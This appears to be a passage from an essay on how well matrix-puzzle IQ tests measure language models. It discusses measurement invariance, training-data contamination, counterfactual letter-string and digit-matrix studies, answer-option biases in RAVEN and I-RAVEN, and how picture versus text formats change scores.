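Another way to compare people and models is to look at which abilities go together. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and compared the results with published data on people. Three of the tasks are supposed to measure working memory, and one group of 345 people had taken two of them, digit span and n-back. In digit span, the test taker repeats a list of digits, and in n-back, they say whether a letter matches the one two or three places earlier. Scores on these two tasks correlated at 0.317 in the people but only 0.076 in the models. Across all five tasks that these people took, however, the difference between people and models in how strongly related tasks correlated could have been due to chance.

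Digit span also provides a real case of reversed difficulty:

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat nine digits in order | 33% correct | 75% correct |
| Repeat three digits backwards | 96% correct | 61% correct |

The long list is much harder than the short one for people but easier for models, probably because the digits stay in a model's input while it answers. The model only has to copy the nine digits, while a person has to remember them. A human memory score calculated from the models' results on the long list would therefore measure how well the models copy.

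Hou and colleagues didn't include matrix puzzles, and only three of the 54 models wrote out their reasoning before answering. They also didn't give people the text versions of the tasks, so the rewriting may have caused some of the differences.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier attempt by Ilić and Gignac to find human-style abilities in models' benchmark scores. They expected separate factors for fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. They found a general factor that affected every benchmark and another that mixed reading and writing with specialised knowledge, but no separate factor for fluid reasoning. The general factor looks a bit like g, although differences in the computing power used for training could also produce it.

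### People from different decades

Invariance can also fail between groups of people. One example is the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. If a test is invariant across generations, higher scores mean that people have more of the ability it measures. Otherwise, some of the rise must have another cause, such as people getting used to this kind of puzzle.

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined five data sets, including Dutch results on the Wechsler adult test from 1967 to 1999. They concluded that invariance between generations was "untenable". On some but not all parts of the tests, one generation had the same advantage over the other at every level of ability, as in the example where practice raised the intercept.

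Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, looked at puzzles more like matrices. They used their theory of why scores on Raven's test and similar tests rose to predict how generations would differ in their patterns of answers. On letter series and word series, the results for people of the same age but from different generations violated invariance. But at least one more recent comparison of generations on Raven's test did satisfy invariance.

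Dutch adults in 1967 and 1999 had far more in common than a person and a language model do. If a test can fail to be invariant between those two groups of adults, it seems rash to assume without checking that it is invariant between people and models. But nobody concludes that Dutch adults in 1967 couldn't reason. Publishers update the norm group, and the test still ranks people within each generation.

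### Ranking models without people

Whether the items measure the same thing in people and in models mostly doesn't matter for ranking models, as long as the items work in the same way for all of them. Kordi and colleagues checked their difficulty estimates on the Qwen3 models, whose results they had not used to make the estimates. These models also got fewer items right as the estimated difficulty rose. So models can share an order of difficulty even if it differs from the human one, and when they do, counting right answers is a reasonable way to rank them.

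Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. They cite image-recognition research in which models kept their order on a rebuilt test even though their percentage scores changed. But they add that rankings are stable only for models trained on the same data, and rival companies use different data.

They also argue that invariance can fail between models. MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions, has 1,763 questions in law and 303 in chemistry. Suppose one model gets 80% in law and 60% in chemistry, and another gets 70% and 95%. The first model scores higher on all these questions together, 77% to 74%, because there are more law questions. A developer could raise a model's total by training it on law, but it would be strange to say that this had made the model more intelligent in general.

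The language an item is written in can also affect how hard it is for a model. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the difficulty of items for models in English and in translation. On a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the items changed in difficulty relative to the others, and on MMLU 31.8% did. Matrix puzzles may be less affected because they contain few words, but Tracking AI gives some models descriptions of the puzzles and others the pictures. When two models are tested in different ways, a difference between them may come from the format.

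### What a failure would and wouldn't show

Models might still be able to reason even if a test turned out not to be invariant. For example, a model could have a low intercept because it misreads pictures, and its IQ score would then be too low. Hou and colleagues say their results can't show that models lack the abilities in question. A lack of invariance would cast doubt on the score of 136, but the model would still have solved the puzzles, and researchers could still study how it did so.

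The title of Sühr and colleagues' paper goes further than its argument. They give good reasons to stop treating a model's score as a measurement of a human trait, but not to stop giving models the puzzles. They also say that a claim to measure something like "machine intelligence" needs strong correlations with indicators of the human trait. A new test made for AI would therefore still need some comparison with human abilities before its makers could say it measures "intelligence" in the ordinary sense.

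It is also hard to say which population a model belongs to. Some researchers treat each model as one test taker, and others treat repeated answers from one model as a population. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results, listed about 4,500 models when Sühr and colleagues wrote, but many were variants of a few originals and so were not independent test takers. New models are released so fast that a representative sample would soon be out of date. A defender of IQ scores could fairly object that nobody can show invariance between people and models if nobody can define the population of models.

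But a tester who knows how hard each item is for people can check a single model without a population of models. The tester asks whether a person with the same total would be likely to solve the same items and miss the others. Säuberli and colleagues did something similar when they compared each model's answers with those expected from an imaginary student of average ability. For a model with 30 right answers out of 35, the tester would look at whether the five mistakes were on items that people also find hard. If they were on the easiest items, the IQ of 136 would describe the model badly. This check needs some wrong answers, so it can't be used on Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 151 by solving every puzzle.

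## Whether the puzzles are new to the model

Claude Fable 5.1 solved all 35 puzzles on Mensa Norway's public test. That result is less impressive if it had seen the puzzles before. Fluid reasoning means solving unfamiliar problems, so a puzzle measures it only if the test taker has to work out the rule. For example, a person who sees an arrow point to twelve, four and eight o'clock for the first time has to notice that it turns 120 degrees at every step, but someone who did the same puzzle last week can get the point by remembering the answer.

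Most people who take a matrix test have not seen its items before. Assuming the same of a language model is much riskier, because its training data may include a large part of the public internet. Researchers use the term "contamination" when a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them.

Contamination can raise an IQ score a lot. Suppose a model can solve 18 of the 35 Mensa puzzles by itself, which gives it an IQ score of 100, and has also memorised the answers to 12 puzzles picked at random. It gets those 12 right and solves about 12 of the other 23, so its score rises to 118. A model that can solve 30 by itself would gain only about 5 points from the same 12 answers, because it would have solved most of those puzzles anyway.

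### Familiar items, formats and rules

A puzzle can be familiar in three ways:

- The test taker may know the item. They have seen this puzzle, or one almost identical to it, perhaps with the answer.
- They may know the format. After a few matrix puzzles, people know that they should look along the rows and that every shape probably matters.
- They may know the rules that test writers reuse. Carpenter and colleagues needed only five types of rule to describe nearly all the items in Raven's advanced test. Someone who has learned those five can try them one by one on drawings they have never seen.

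Knowing the rules removes part of the work a puzzle was meant to require, though the solver still has to work out which figures belong together and keep track of several rules at once.

Psychologists who use computers to write test items distinguish between two kinds of features. Sommer and Arendasy (2025) explain in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* that "radicals", such as the number of rules, affect how hard an item is, while "incidentals" are surface features that don't. Replacing the arrow in the clock puzzle with a spoon changes an incidental. The new puzzle is a clone of the old one, so it is easier for anyone who remembers how the old one worked.

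### What practice does for people

People also practise for tests. The table shows the average practice gains that Sommer and Arendasy report from research on many kinds of ability test. One standard deviation is 15 IQ points.

| Preparation | Gain in standard deviations | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how the test works, without practising | Negligible | About 0 |
| Taking a different version of the test earlier | 0.22–0.23 | About 3 |
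| Taking the same test earlier | 0.37–0.42 | About 6 |
| Practising on sample items | 0.22–0.40 | 3–6 |
| Coaching by an instructor | 0.33–0.64 | 5–10 |

People improve on a second test even when its items are different, so they must learn something besides the answers. When the new items differ only on the surface, people often gain almost as much as they would from retaking the identical test. Sommer and Arendasy favour the explanation that test takers gradually learn which strategies work on which items. In one eye-tracking study, people switched to more effective strategies after a tutorial.

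People who practise matrices get better at them, but there is little sign that they reason better in general. Cronbach and Meehl asked whether coaching also improves schoolwork, and by that standard, this is evidence against treating the extra points as extra ability. The tests are still useful for people who have prepared, since their scores are related to g in much the same way as before.

Some of the gain can make a score more accurate. Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019), in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, gave people a matrix test seven times. Scores rose most at the second sitting and by smaller amounts up to the fourth. Anxiety lowered scores only at the first two sittings, so part of the early gain probably came from people calming down and showing what they could do. Misunderstood instructions can also hold people back. A language model can misunderstand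 a task too, so it may be fairer to show it a worked example first, as testers do with people.

The figures for people are a poor guide to how much practice helps a model. A well-coached person might do a few hundred sample items, while a developer can train a model on millions. The DeepMind network learned everything it knew about matrices from practice, so practice accounted for its whole score. Taking ten points off a model's IQ score for coaching therefore would not correct it.

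### GPT-3 against students

Researchers first argued at length about whether the puzzles were new to the model in the case of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates reasoning models. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 couldn't take images as input, so the researchers invented matrices of digits. For example, if the first two rows are 2 5 6 and 5 6 2, and the third starts with 6 2, the missing digit is 5. The rule in this example, a distribution of three values, is also used in Raven's test.

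GPT-3 did better than the average of 40 students on every type of digit matrix. Its odds of giving the right answer were 1.88 times theirs when it had to produce the answer, and 6.27 times theirs when it could choose from a list. Some students did better than GPT-3, and the best one solved every problem. On letter-string analogies, GPT-3's odds of giving the right answer were 1.76 times those of 57 students. GPT-3 tended to do worse on the same types of problem as the students did, with a correlation of 0.70 across types of letter string and 0.39 across types of matrix.

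Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 could reason by analogy about problems it had never been trained on. Their best evidence was the digit matrices, which GPT-3 could not have seen because the researchers had just invented them. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, later replicated the digit-matrix effects with Mixtral-8x7B, a model anyone can download, so the result was not specific to GPT-3.

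The digit matrices were new items in a new format, but their rules came from Raven's test, which dates from the 1930s. The digits also left the solver with less work to do, as Lott's written descriptions of the Mensa puzzles did. Letter-string puzzles were less clearly new, since people had discussed similar ones on websites for years.

### The same puzzles in a shuffled alphabet

In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected that nobody could claim GPT-3 was solving new problems without ruling out that it had memorised similar ones. During peer review, Webb and colleagues had acknowledged that GPT-3 might have trained on letter-string puzzles. They had asked GPT-3 whether it knew such puzzles, and Hodel and West considered its answer weak evidence. ChatGPT produced examples when Hodel and West asked for some, but this was only circumstantial evidence about GPT-3, because ChatGPT had more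 training data. Hodel and West also conceded that it is nearly impossible to prove that something is absent from a model's training data.

They had another explanation for why the same puzzles were hard for both GPT-3 and the students. People rarely write out solutions to puzzles they can't solve, so a model would have fewer of those solutions to learn from.

Researchers can test for memorisation without seeing the training data. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models on familiar tasks under unusual conditions, which it called counterfactual tasks. For example, someone who understands addition can also add in base 9, where 15 + 16 is 32 because carrying starts at nine. A model that has only learned base-10 sums will tend to answer 31. GPT-4 and other models mostly did better than chance on such tasks, so some of their skill transferred, but they did worse than on the ordinary versions.

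Hodel and West did the same with letter strings. They reordered the alphabet and gave the solver the new order with each puzzle. The new order begins x y l k w b f z t n and later includes q a h v g m.

If q a h v becomes q a h m, what does k w b f become? Only the last letter changes, from v to m. In this alphabet, the letters after v are g and then m, so the last letter has moved two places forward. The letter two places after f is t, so the answer is k w b t. A solver who reverts to the ordinary alphabet might move f two places to h and answer k w b h.

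In the study, 121 students at the University of Washington each solved 18 puzzles. A third of the puzzles were ordinary, a third used steps of two letters, and a third used both steps of two letters and the shuffled alphabet. The students did about equally well on all three groups. On the shuffled alphabet, GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six types of puzzle. It did about as well as before on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting the letters, neither of which requires finding a new letter in the alphabet.

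### More alphabets and a moved gap

Hodel and West had tested one model with one alphabet. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 28 alphabets in which between 2 and 20 letters had moved, and with others made of symbols. They recruited 263 people online for comparison. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about as well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabets became less familiar.

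When a puzzle also required applying the rule to something different, such as numbers or a reversed string, people averaged only 36% and GPT-4 27%. The gap shrank from 30 points to 9, mostly because people scored much lower than before.

Lewis and Mitchell then went back to the digit matrices, this time with 301 people. In one version, they moved the gap from the bottom-right corner to a random cell. In another, they replaced the digits with symbols.

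| | Original digit matrices | Gap in a random cell | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Using symbols hardly changed the scores, which counts against the idea that the models had only learned patterns in numbers. But moving the gap lowered both models' scores by about 33 points. A person who knows that each row contains a 2, a 5 and a 6 can fill a gap in the middle as easily as one at the end. When tested on where the gap was, GPT-4 answered correctly all nine times.

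### The argument about counting

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) replies that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To see that m comes two places after v, the solver has to find both letters in a list and count. Language models of the time were known to count badly, so GPT-4 might understand the analogy and still give the wrong answer because it miscounted.

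To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run small programs. Without being told to count, it usually wrote a program that looked up each letter's position. Counting from zero, the letters in q a h v are at positions 12, 13, 14 and 15, and those in q a h m are at 12, 13, 14 and 17. GPT-4 found that the last position rises by two, applied the same change to k w b f, and got k w b t.

When it used code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two. Separate groups of 99 and 97 people did about equally well. In the journal version of the paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that GPT-4 without code got 21.7% right. The version that could run code got 22.5% when told not to, so the improvement must have come from the code. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning in words also helped, but much less.

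One set of mistakes fits their explanation especially well. GPT-4 was given ten puzzles that required extending a sequence by a step of two letters. On nine of them, it assumed the step was one letter instead of measuring it with code, and got the puzzle wrong. On the other puzzle, it measured the step and answered correctly.

In their reply, Webb and colleagues also had to deal with contamination, because this version of GPT-4 was trained on data up to December 2023, months after Hodel and West put their puzzles online. They therefore shuffled the alphabet again. GPT-4 with code did almost equally well with the new alphabet, so it had not simply memorised the published answers.

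Lewis and Mitchell disagreed, arguing that the solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter, only what it means for one letter to follow another in the alphabet provided. GPT-4 met that requirement, because it could name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet every time. They also pointed out that the code turned an unfamiliar letter puzzle into a familiar number puzzle. Webb and colleagues answered that people do this too, and that recasting a new problem as an old one is a large part of what analogy is for.

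### What the letter strings established

Both sides had good evidence about GPT-4's skill with the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell found that it could name the letter after f. Webb and colleagues found that it gave the correct distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time. The puzzle requires both skills, because the solver has to work out the step from one pair of strings and then apply it to another.

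Counting is hard to treat as a side issue, because noticing that m is two places after v is a large part of finding the rule that the item was written to test. But people can look over a printed alphabet as often as they like, whereas GPT-4 without code had to answer immediately. A person who had to answer at a glance would probably do much worse too.

I think the critics clearly showed that GPT-3's success on ordinary letter strings poorly predicted its performance on altered ones. Anyone who had relied on the original scores would have expected GPT-3 to do about as well as students on a shuffled alphabet, but it did much worse. The critics didn't show, however, that the models were unable to find relations. Code can look up the positions of letters, but GPT-4 still had to work out what to look up and what to do with the result.

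The moved gap is harder for Webb and colleagues to explain, since it involves no alphabet. It may also add a separate difficulty, because a language model can fill a gap in the last cell by continuing the pattern, which its training prepares it to do, but can't fill a gap in the middle that way. Lewis and Mitchell also asked for the answer without any working. If the gap's position explains the result, the models' 81% on the original matrices depended partly on a convenient layout, which is a reason to distrust that score as a measure of reasoning.

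A drop in scores on altered items is therefore ambiguous until someone finds its cause. Hodel and West themselves warned against reading too much into comparisons with people. Adults would beat children on many of these puzzles, but that wouldn't mean children can't reason.

### Newer models on the same alphabet

Models released since then have mostly overcome the difficulty. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them 1,200 shuffled-alphabet puzzles of the type Webb and colleagues had used:

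| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the study by Webb and colleagues averaged 51.5% on puzzles with steps of two letters, so four of the five models beat them. Long and colleagues mention no code tool, which suggests that the models kept track of the letters in their written working. This supports the view that the old failures weren't caused by a complete inability to reason by analogy. Language models in 2026 can generally do these puzzles, though GLM-5.3 still does them badly.

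Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer, so some of the remaining mistakes may be answers that followed another valid rule. With steps of two letters, Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% right when it had to repair a sequence with one wrong letter, although it did well on most other types of puzzle. In 2024, GPT-4 with code solved none of its 20 repair puzzles, but in 16 of them it followed a different rule that also fitted the example.

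The results are weaker evidence about how the model handles new puzzles than they would have been in 2023. Every puzzle used the same shuffled alphabet, probably the one Hodel and West had published three years earlier. Anyone can download the original puzzles, so GPT-5.4 may have trained on them. The 26 letters have about 4 × 10^26 possible orders, so future testers could easily use a new order for every puzzle.

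### Longer rows and uncertain values

Researchers have altered matrix puzzles in a similar way. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *I-RAVEN-X*, started from I-RAVEN, a public set of computer-generated matrices whose answers are also online. They wrote each cell as numbers that stand for features such as shape, size and colour. A simple puzzle of this kind might look like this:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
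|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 8, 4 | 9, 8, 4 | 5, 8, 4 |
| Row 2 | 5, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 9, 3, 6 |
| Row 3 | 9, 7, 1 | 5, 7, 1 | ? |

The first number is always 2, 5 or 9, once each per row, so 2 is missing. The other two stay constant along the row, so the answer is 2, 7, 1. I-RAVEN-X makes such puzzles harder in four ways:

| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Rows of ten cells instead of three | Whether the model can follow a rule over more steps |
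| Up to 1,000 possible values per feature instead of 10 | Whether a rule the model knows still works with unusual values |
| Up to ten random extra numbers in every cell | Whether the model can ignore features that follow no rule |
| Probabilities instead of definite values, such as a 75% chance of 290 and smaller chances of 289 and 291 | Whether the model can cope with an unclear view of the puzzle |

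Camposampiero and colleagues compared two ordinary language models with two reasoning models from January 2025. The table gives the percentage of whole puzzles each model solved. Random guessing would get 12.5%.

| Model | Original | Longer rows, more values | Plus ten extra numbers | Plus uncertain values | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B (ordinary) | 85.0 | 74.2 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
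| GPT-4 (ordinary) | 93.2 | 76.6 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 86.6 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 75.6 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 80.6 | 82.8 | 77.0 | 63.0 | 23.2 |

Longer rows and more values hurt the ordinary models more than the reasoning models. DeepSeek R1 even improved slightly, which would be surprising if it had memorised the public answers. The ordinary models also had more help, since their scores combine 21 prompts per puzzle, while the reasoning models got one.

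The ordinary models are worse at these puzzles than their scores suggest. Some features follow a sum, where the last number in a row is, for example, the total of the nine before it. GPT-4 predicted only 8.4% of these features correctly in the long rows, yet it solved 76.6% of the puzzles. A model can score this high without working out sums because only two of the three features can follow one, each about a quarter of the time, and the answer options offer only two values per feature. A model that handled every other rule perfectly and guessed at sums would get each of those two features right 7/8 of the time, so it would solve (7/8)², or about 77%, of the puzzles.

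For the same reason, one of the main comparisons in *I-RAVEN-X* probably exaggerates the advantage of reasoning models. On features that follow a sum, the reasoning models' average accuracy fell from 80.5% to 63.0%, while the ordinary models' fell from 59.3% to 4.4%. But the reasoning models chose from the listed answers, so guessing alone would get them about 50%. The ordinary models apparently had to predict the number without seeing the options, since guessing between two values would have scored far above 4.4%.

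The drop to 17% and 23% is the most striking result, but its cause is unclear. On puzzles with both extra numbers and uncertain values, o3-mini wrote an average of 18,482 tokens per puzzle with a limit of 25,000, so it may often have run out of tokens. But DeepSeek R1 used only about 7,000 and did almost as badly. Camposampiero and colleagues did not test people on these puzzles, and I suspect most people would give up on a row of ten cells with 13 uncertain numbers in each. Without a human comparison, the result shows a limit of these two models but does not show that people reason more robustly.

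### Unpublished, generated and altered puzzles

Testers have three main ways to keep puzzles new, and each leaves something out:

| Remedy | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the items unpublished | Memorised answers | The items may leak, and outsiders can't check their quality |
| Generate new items by computer | Memorised answers, even after many tests | Developers can train on items from the same generator |
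| Alter familiar items | Success that depends on the usual form | The change may add a separate difficulty, and it stops being new once published |

Unpublished items, such as those in Tracking AI's offline test, are the simplest remedy, but they are hard to keep secret for long. Testers normally have to send the items to the computers of the company whose model they are testing, so a tester who uses the same items for years has to trust every company not to keep them. In human testing, Sommer and Arendasy report that once test takers share items, the items become easier, distinguish less well between strong and weak test takers, and can start to measure long-term memory.

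Automatic item generation avoids reusing puzzles. A psychologist writes a template that fixes the features that determine difficulty (radicals), and a program varies the surface features (incidentals) to produce as many items as needed. If the template predicts how hard its items are for people, testers can give every model new puzzles without collecting new human norms each time. But items from one template are clones, differing only in their surface features. People who have practised on clones gain almost as much as people who have seen the test itself, and a model might too.

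Altered items come closest to testing whether a model can use a rule outside its usual setting. They are most informative when the tester also gives them to people and separately checks the extra steps that the alteration adds, as the two sides in the letter-string dispute eventually did between them. For example, a tester should check whether the model can locate letters in a shuffled alphabet, or locate the gap in a puzzle where it has been moved.

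None of these remedies stops a developer from training a model on the puzzle format. A developer could do this without intending to cheat. A program can check the answers to matrix puzzles automatically, so the puzzles could be part of a large collection of reasoning exercises used for training. Even GPT-5.6's score of 136 on unpublished puzzles may therefore partly reflect practice with the format.

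## How answer options and the form of the puzzle change the score

Puzzles usually come with a list of possible answers, and a model can sometimes find the right one from the list alone, even if the puzzle is new to every model. The form of a puzzle can also lower a score, for example when a model could work out the rule but misreads the drawing.

### Options that give the answer away

The best-known case is RAVEN (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019), a set of 70,000 computer-generated matrix puzzles. The program picks a layout, such as one shape per cell, and a rule for each feature, such as "the shapes get darker along the row". It fills in the nine cells according to the rules and removes the last one, which becomes the right answer. It makes the seven wrong answers by copying the right one and changing one feature in each copy.

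This sounds sensible, because every distractor is nearly right and a solver who misses one rule can easily fall for it. But suppose the right answer is a large grey square, and the program produces these options:

| Option | Shape | Shade | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Circle | Grey | Large |
| 2 | Square | Black | Large |
| 3 | Square | Grey | Small |
| 4 | Square | Grey | Large |
| 5 | Triangle | Grey | Large |
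| 6 | Square | White | Large |
| 7 | Square | Grey | Medium |
| 8 | Pentagon | Grey | Large |

Five of the eight answer options are squares, six are grey and six are large. Someone who picks the most common value of each feature will choose option 4, the right answer, without seeing the matrix. This works because each distractor differs from the right answer in only one feature.

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, trained networks on the answer options alone, without the matrix. Guessing would get 12.5% right. A standard image-recognition network got about 72%. CoPINet, a network designed for matrix puzzles, got about 94%, compared with about 91% when it was also given the matrix.

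Hu and colleagues then created I-RAVEN by keeping the matrices and replacing the answer options. Their program starts with the right answer, say a large grey square, and adds a copy with another shape, such as a large grey circle. It then adds black copies of both, making four options, and smaller copies of all four, making eight. Half the options are now squares, half are grey and half are large, so picking the most common shape, colour and size no longer identifies the answer. Networks that saw only these options got 12% to 14% right, which is close to guessing. CoPINet got only about 46% right even when it also saw the matrix.

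Even with balanced options, partial knowledge improves the odds of guessing right. Someone who has found the rules for shape and shade, but not for size, can rule out six of the eight I-RAVEN options and has a 50% chance of picking the right one from the remaining two. In the RAVEN example above, the same knowledge would leave three options. Partial knowledge also explains how GPT-4 could solve most of the long-row puzzles in I-RAVEN-X while getting nearly all the sums wrong.

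### The same flaw in tests for people

Psychologists have found that the answer options in their own tests can give away the right answer. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* (Pallentin, Danner and Rummel, 2023) reports that counting the features that recur across the options identifies the right answer to about half of the items in Raven's advanced test. In four newer matrix tests, the share ranges from 35% to 75%. Someone who used this method on the half of Raven's items where it works and guessed at the rest would get about 56% right without looking at the matrices. By comparison, the weakest student in the first experiment by Carpenter and colleagues got 14 of 34 items right, or 41%.

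People do use such strategies, because they take less effort than finding the rules. Pallentin and colleagues note that more able people use them less often, and that people who rely on them tend to score worse. This limits how much the strategies undermine the test for humans. A network's training rewards right answers however the network reaches them, so it does not favor finding the rules.

Pallentin and colleagues designed their own test, the HeiQ, with a distractor for each combination of rules a solver might get right or wrong. If an item has one rule for shape and one for position, some distractors follow only the shape rule, some only the position rule, and some neither. Counting no longer helps, and a wrong answer shows which rule the solver missed. In a sample of 683 people, mostly German students, HeiQ scores were more closely related to school grades than scores on Raven's test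 were. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.81, so Raven's test is evidently still useful for people despite the flaw.

A tester can check whether a model can answer any multiple-choice puzzle test without seeing the puzzles by giving it the options without the matrices. Mensa Norway's puzzles have six options each, so a model should get about one in six right by guessing. A much higher score would mean either that the options hint at the answers or that the model has memorized these public puzzles.

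### Choosing an answer and making one

Some people solve a matrix puzzle by working out the missing figure and then looking for it among the options. Others go through the options and cross out those that don't fit. According to *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions*, people who work out the figure first get higher scores, and their scores are better evidence of general ability.

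Test makers have tried to stop people from finding the answer by eliminating options. *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* describes a test with an extra option, "no alternative correct", so that a solver who has ruled out all but one of the figures still can't be sure the last one is right. A more thorough remedy is to remove the options and have people build the missing figure on a screen. *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank* cites evidence that this improves construct validity.

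Making an answer also nearly eliminates lucky guesses. If a model can solve a share s of the puzzles and guesses at the rest, its expected score with n options is:

expected score = s + (1 − s) / n

Guessing raises the scores of weak models much more than those of strong ones. With eight options, it adds an average of 12.5 percentage points to the score of a model that can't solve any of the puzzles, but only about one point to the score of a model that can solve 90% of them. In a single run of the Mensa test, though, a strong model that can't solve one of the puzzles still has a one in six chance of gaining three IQ points by guessing.

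The position of the right answer can also change the score. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the MMLU exam questions four times, with the right answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. When the models had to answer directly, accuracy varied between positions by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and by 15.3 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by 56.9 points.

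Asking models to think step by step usually reduced the variation, from 8.1 points to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, for example. Li and colleagues found that models with a reasoning mode were almost unaffected. There were exceptions, such as a 20.8-point variation for GPT-5.2 in Chinese. These results are for knowledge questions, and matrix puzzles may behave differently. If they don't, a variation of 3.6 points would equal about four IQ points on a 35-puzzle test. Shuffling the options for every run, as Tan and colleagues did with the children's puzzles, averages out the variation, but repeating the test with the options in the same order does not.

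### What a description does for the solver

A written description of a puzzle, like those Tracking AI gives some models, does some of the solver's work. How much depends on its form:

| Step | Drawing | Description in sentences | List of features for each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make out the figures | Left to the solver | Done | Done |
| Decide which figures belong together | Left to the solver | Partly done | Done |
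| Decide which features might matter | Left to the solver | Partly done | Mostly done |
| Find the rules | Left to the solver | Left to the solver | Left to the solver |
| Keep track of several rules | Left to the solver | Left to the solver | Left to the solver, who can reread the list |

A list of features for one puzzle cell might read "shape: square; line: slanted; texture: dark". It leaves out whatever its writer thought irrelevant, such as the exact length of the line. In a hard item, choosing the right features can be most of the difficulty. A high score on such lists therefore shows that a model can find rules among features that someone else has chosen.

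Text can also obscure the layout of a puzzle. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) points out that two vertically adjacent cells may be dozens of tokens apart when the grid is written out row by row, so a model reading the text has to work out that they are neighbours. Given a picture, the same model keeps the overall layout but tends to misread individual cells. Since either format can affect the score, testers should try both.

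### The NeuroCognition matrices

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, compared pictures with text, and choosing with making an answer. Their benchmark, NeuroCognition, adapts three psychological tests, including Raven's matrices. The picture version uses 140 puzzles from RAVEN, each with its eight options. The text version has 200 matrices made of strings of characters. A simple one might look like this:

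| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | kt | bqe | wmrz |
| Row 2 | 58 | 914 | 3702 |
| Row 3 | +% | =&@ | ? |

Each row uses one kind of character, and the strings get one character longer from left to right, so the missing cell needs four symbols. In one format, the solver picks from eight strings. In the other, the solver writes a string, and a program accepts any string that follows the rules.

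| | Pictures, eight options | Text, eight options | Text, own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 54% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 56% | 39% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10% | 69% | 56% |

The human figure for pictures comes from the earlier work on RAVEN, and the figures for text come from a pilot in which nine people, aged 18 to 31, solved 15 puzzles in each format. Because the pilot was so small and individual scores differed widely, either text average could easily be off by ten points. Grok 4 Fast's 69% with options is probably above the human average, but GPT-5's 54% might not be.

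People did far better with the pictures, while all three models did far better with the text. This contrast is much too large to be due to chance. The text puzzles are different puzzles with different rules, not descriptions of the pictures, and people's results suggest that the text puzzles are harder. So the models' low picture scores can't be due only to harder rules, and poor vision is the most likely cause.

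Haznitrama and colleagues argue that both versions measure fluid reasoning, because fluid reasoning by definition doesn't depend on whether a problem comes in words or pictures. That doesn't follow, because a particular test may also require good eyesight or careful counting of letters, even if the ability itself doesn't depend on the format.

The models' ranking also depended on the format. GPT-5 did worst of the three when choosing from options and best when writing its own answer. People's averages hardly differed between formats, which is a little surprising because options allow lucky guesses. If people had guessed whenever they couldn't solve a puzzle, a score of 43% with eight options would mean they could solve only about 35%. Perhaps the distractors misled them, or perhaps writing an answer was easier because the program accepted more than one answer.

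Testers also learn more about mistakes from written answers. In one puzzle, the missing string needed four capital letters and five lowercase vowels. GPT-5 wrote "aeiOuEsTH", which has the right number of capitals but only four lowercase vowels. A wrong choice among eight options might have revealed much less.

The options may have affected the results. The pictures come from the original RAVEN, so a solver who could see the options clearly could have found most of the answers by counting which features were most common among them. The models' low scores suggest that they didn't do this. In the text version, the distractors are also altered copies of the right answer, so models may be able to infer the answer from those options too. That could be one reason Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast did better when they had options. Testing them with the options but without the matrices would show whether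 it was.

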